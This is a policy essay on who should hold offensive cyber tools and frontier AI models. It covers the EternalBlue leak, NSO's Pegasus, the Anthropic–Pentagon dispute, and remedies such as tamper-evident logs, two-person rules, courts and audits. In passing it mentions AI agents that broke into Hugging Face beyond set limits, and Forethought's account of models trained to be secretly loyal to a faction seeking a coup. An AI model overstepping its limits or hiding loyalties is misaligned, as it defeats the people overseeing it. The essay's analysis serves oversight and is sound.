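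The process was also built for small numbers of flaws. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, once estimated that the NSA held only "dozens" of zero-days, according to International Business Times UK. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Judging by Glasswing's results, a board that meets monthly could not debate even a small fraction of the flaws an agency might find with a model like Mythos. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), written with Healey, argues that the growing number of flaws requires changes to the process. One workable change would be to disclose flaws automatically and have the board consider only those that an agency asks to keep.

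Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. Dark Reading reports that the charter requires yearly reports to Congress, one classified and one unclassified, and that agencies can seek exceptions through the National Security Council. Joyce expected the yearly figures to disprove talk of "massive stockpiles". The first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but they left out how many it kept. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, Kenway and Garcia (2021) judged that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. The problem is worse because the NSA, which has the most to gain from secrecy, runs the secretariat.

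### EternalBlue

The NSA reportedly used an exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years before losing control of it. EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It worked without any mistake by the user, so a program carrying it could spread from machine to machine on its own.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the EternalBlue exploit. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw it used only after discovering the theft, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

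On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other care trusts in England's National Health Service, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

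NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. According to Moody's figures, many organisations take longer than that to install a patch, so warning Microsoft after the theft was unlikely to protect everyone. An earlier warning would have protected far more people, but the NSA would have lost a tool that former officials considered exceptionally productive.

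The CIA also lost hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak. The agency's own investigators found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network lacked effective monitoring. They concluded that if the thief had given the material to a foreign state and no one had published it, the CIA might never have learned of the loss.

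Two of the world's best-resourced intelligence agencies failed to keep their exploits secret, which weakens the argument that a state is the safest custodian. Losing a model would be worse than losing EternalBlue, because no single patch could make the model useless.

### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and gives the customer access to its messages, camera and microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against serious crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

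Some customers used Pegasus against journalists anyway. In January 2022 the research and campaign groups Citizen Lab and Access Now reported finding traces of it on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. Twenty-two of them worked for El Faro, a news site that had been investigating the government.

Export licensing screens the buyer before the sale but does little to control whom the buyer later targets. NSO said it did not operate Pegasus for its customers and could examine their records only after somebody complained. It has cut off some customers for misuse, but by then they had read their victims' messages.

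Stronger pressure came from outside the arrangement. The US Commerce Department put the spyware company NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, and Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. WhatsApp sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and in 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp roughly $168 million. The judge reduced the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case took six years, and few victims could afford a lawsuit that long. The Pall Mall Process's voluntary guidelines are meant to get sellers to act sooner.

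An AI developer can watch its customers more closely than NSO did if the model runs on computers the developer can monitor. It loses much of this advantage when an agency runs the model inside a classified system, where contract terms and built-in refusals are the main restraints the developer has left. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that would allow their models to run on such systems. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over both kinds of restraint.

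### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides could not agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

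On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label bars the military from using Claude and stops contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association for technology companies, compares the rulings:

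| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A procurement law that covers the military | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Result | For Anthropic on all but one claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate against Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |

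Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they give opposite explanations for one official's decision. Judge Rita Lin, in California, wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

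The appeals court considered what Anthropic could do to the model and treated its motives as irrelevant. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. On that reading, a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against people who act by deception, and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

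On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

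### Who may set conditions on a government user

The Pentagon's case rests on reliability and democratic authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. A commander can't base plans on a tool that may refuse an order. The court's majority added that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", and the president, unlike Anthropic's managers, was elected.

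Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly and has no ties to any foreign adversary. A government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy from somebody else. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in their Pentagon work. Anthropic considered this a punishment for its views and therefore a violation of its right to free speech.

The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude but a weaker reason to blacklist the company, since cancelling the contract would have removed Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. The argument for blacklisting is harder to dismiss for contractors' systems, where a model that refuses a task could also delay military work.

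Neither side's position reliably limits what a government user can do. A company can drop its conditions when its managers change or a large contract is at stake, and the Pentagon can turn to another supplier. RUSI adds that a company with a supply-chain designation has little power to refuse the government's other requests, and that companies could better resist such pressure if they all followed one published standard. "All lawful purposes" restrains the military only as far as the law does. Congress could settle the dispute by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

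### When a few people hold most of the power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a state. This would be a much greater abuse than an unlawful search or hoarding a software flaw. Past plotters needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some refused. If AI systems could do that work, plotters would need far fewer willing people.

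The Forethought paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. The leader of a country or company could openly insist on AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person or group, and later systems might inherit that loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Restricting access to a model creates some of this third danger, so the paper recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. It also recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and test them for hidden loyalties.

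The argument is mostly about systems more capable than those of 2026, and nobody can test it directly. Competition has so far worked against a monopoly. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about three weeks, so Anthropic could not have used it for long against defenders who had nothing comparable. But measuring a lead by public releases leaves out models that companies use only internally, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Such models are a further reason for the safeguards on use "behind closed doors" that Toh recommends in work for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

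Competition between companies is also a weaker restraint if the government is a customer of them all. RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, as the government did when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A government that owned part of a developer would profit from the developer's sales while deciding whether its models were safe to sell.

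More organisations may soon also have permission to attack. In the summer of 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a programme to let private companies conduct surveillance and other cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Just Security explains that a group counts as a target if it commits cybercrime against American interests and is not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. A group is presumed to have no link to a government unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show one. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but it does not exclude the use of autonomous AI agents. A company that misjudged its target could attack a foreign state.

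### Five possible remedies

By December 2026, some form of each of the main proposed remedies already existed, though usually for a different purpose or only for some holders:

| Remedy | What already operates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Anthropic's public fingerprints of the flaws it has found | How a custodian uses its own model |
| Two-party authorisation | OpenAI's approval rule for code on its research infrastructure | Most offensive uses by companies and agencies |
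| Court orders | Judges' approval of hacking by British agencies, and of FBI searches in the United States | US military and intelligence operations against foreigners abroad |
| Legislative reporting | Notice to Congress of sensitive military cyber operations | Companies' internal use |
| Outside audit | Six US companies' promise to hire auditors by 31 December | Government users |

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite history. Each entry gets a fingerprint, or hash, that depends on both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

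fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Each fingerprint in the log depends on all the records before it, so deleting the record of an attack changes every later fingerprint. The custodian sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider each day, so it can't recalculate them without being detected. The outsider learns nothing about the operations until an investigation requires the full log. Such a log would have helped the CIA work out what its thief had taken, and Just Security calls for a similar one for every AI system in the new programme. The secret August framework reportedly requires detailed logs of access to a model under review, but no public rule requires that outsiders be able to detect changes to them. A log also can't record what someone does with a copy of the model on another machine, and it restrains people only if someone reads it.

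Two-party authorisation can stop an abuse before it happens. Suppose each of two officials would wrongly approve one abusive request in ten. Both would approve one in a hundred if they judge independently, but one in ten if the second always follows the first. Two employees of the same chief executive, or two officers under the same general, may be closer to the second case. Code locks on nuclear weapons kept the code and the weapon in different hands for a similar reason.

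A two-person rule also has to cover everyone who could do harm. The NSA announced one for system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden took a large number of its documents. In 2016 investigators found that another contractor, Harold Martin, had taken home a huge amount of secret material over about two decades.

Court orders are a more independent check, because a judge doesn't work for the agency that wants to attack. Britain has gone furthest. A minister who authorises an intelligence agency to hack a device normally needs a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, to approve the warrant first. In urgent cases the commissioner must review it afterwards, within three working days. The commissioners' office has also overseen the British equivalent of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2022. In the United States, a Texas court in 2021 allowed the FBI to enter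 hundreds of private email servers and remove tools that hackers had left there.

Secret courts may still approve nearly every request. The US court that hears applications for foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 between 1979 and 2012. That doesn't prove the court approved applications without scrutiny, because judges required changes to some of them and lawyers may have dropped weak ones before filing. But the court usually hears only the government's side. An AI agent makes decisions too fast for a judge to approve each one, so a court order would have to set limits in advance, such as which networks the agent may enter and when it must stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that a model may not stay within such limits.

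Legislators can look at a whole programme instead of a single request. US law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. But the notice comes after the attack, and members can't discuss classified details with voters. A proposal in Just Security would also require notice of every decision on whether an AI system is fit for the new programme, including refusals, with the reasons. Reports are most useful when legislators check them in person. Holifield's subcommittee visited bases in Europe and learned how weak American control of the nuclear weapons there had become.

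Outside auditors can check whether the other controls work, for example by asking an employee to try to make a forbidden copy of the weights. The companies have promised to hire auditors, but they choose and pay them, so Bullock's concern about undemanding audits applies here too. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and receiving their findings directly.

Oversight of government users falls mostly to inspectors general, who work inside each agency but also report to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. An auditor of a state custodian would therefore need protection from dismissal by the officials it investigates. It would also need staff with the security clearances to examine the offensive work.
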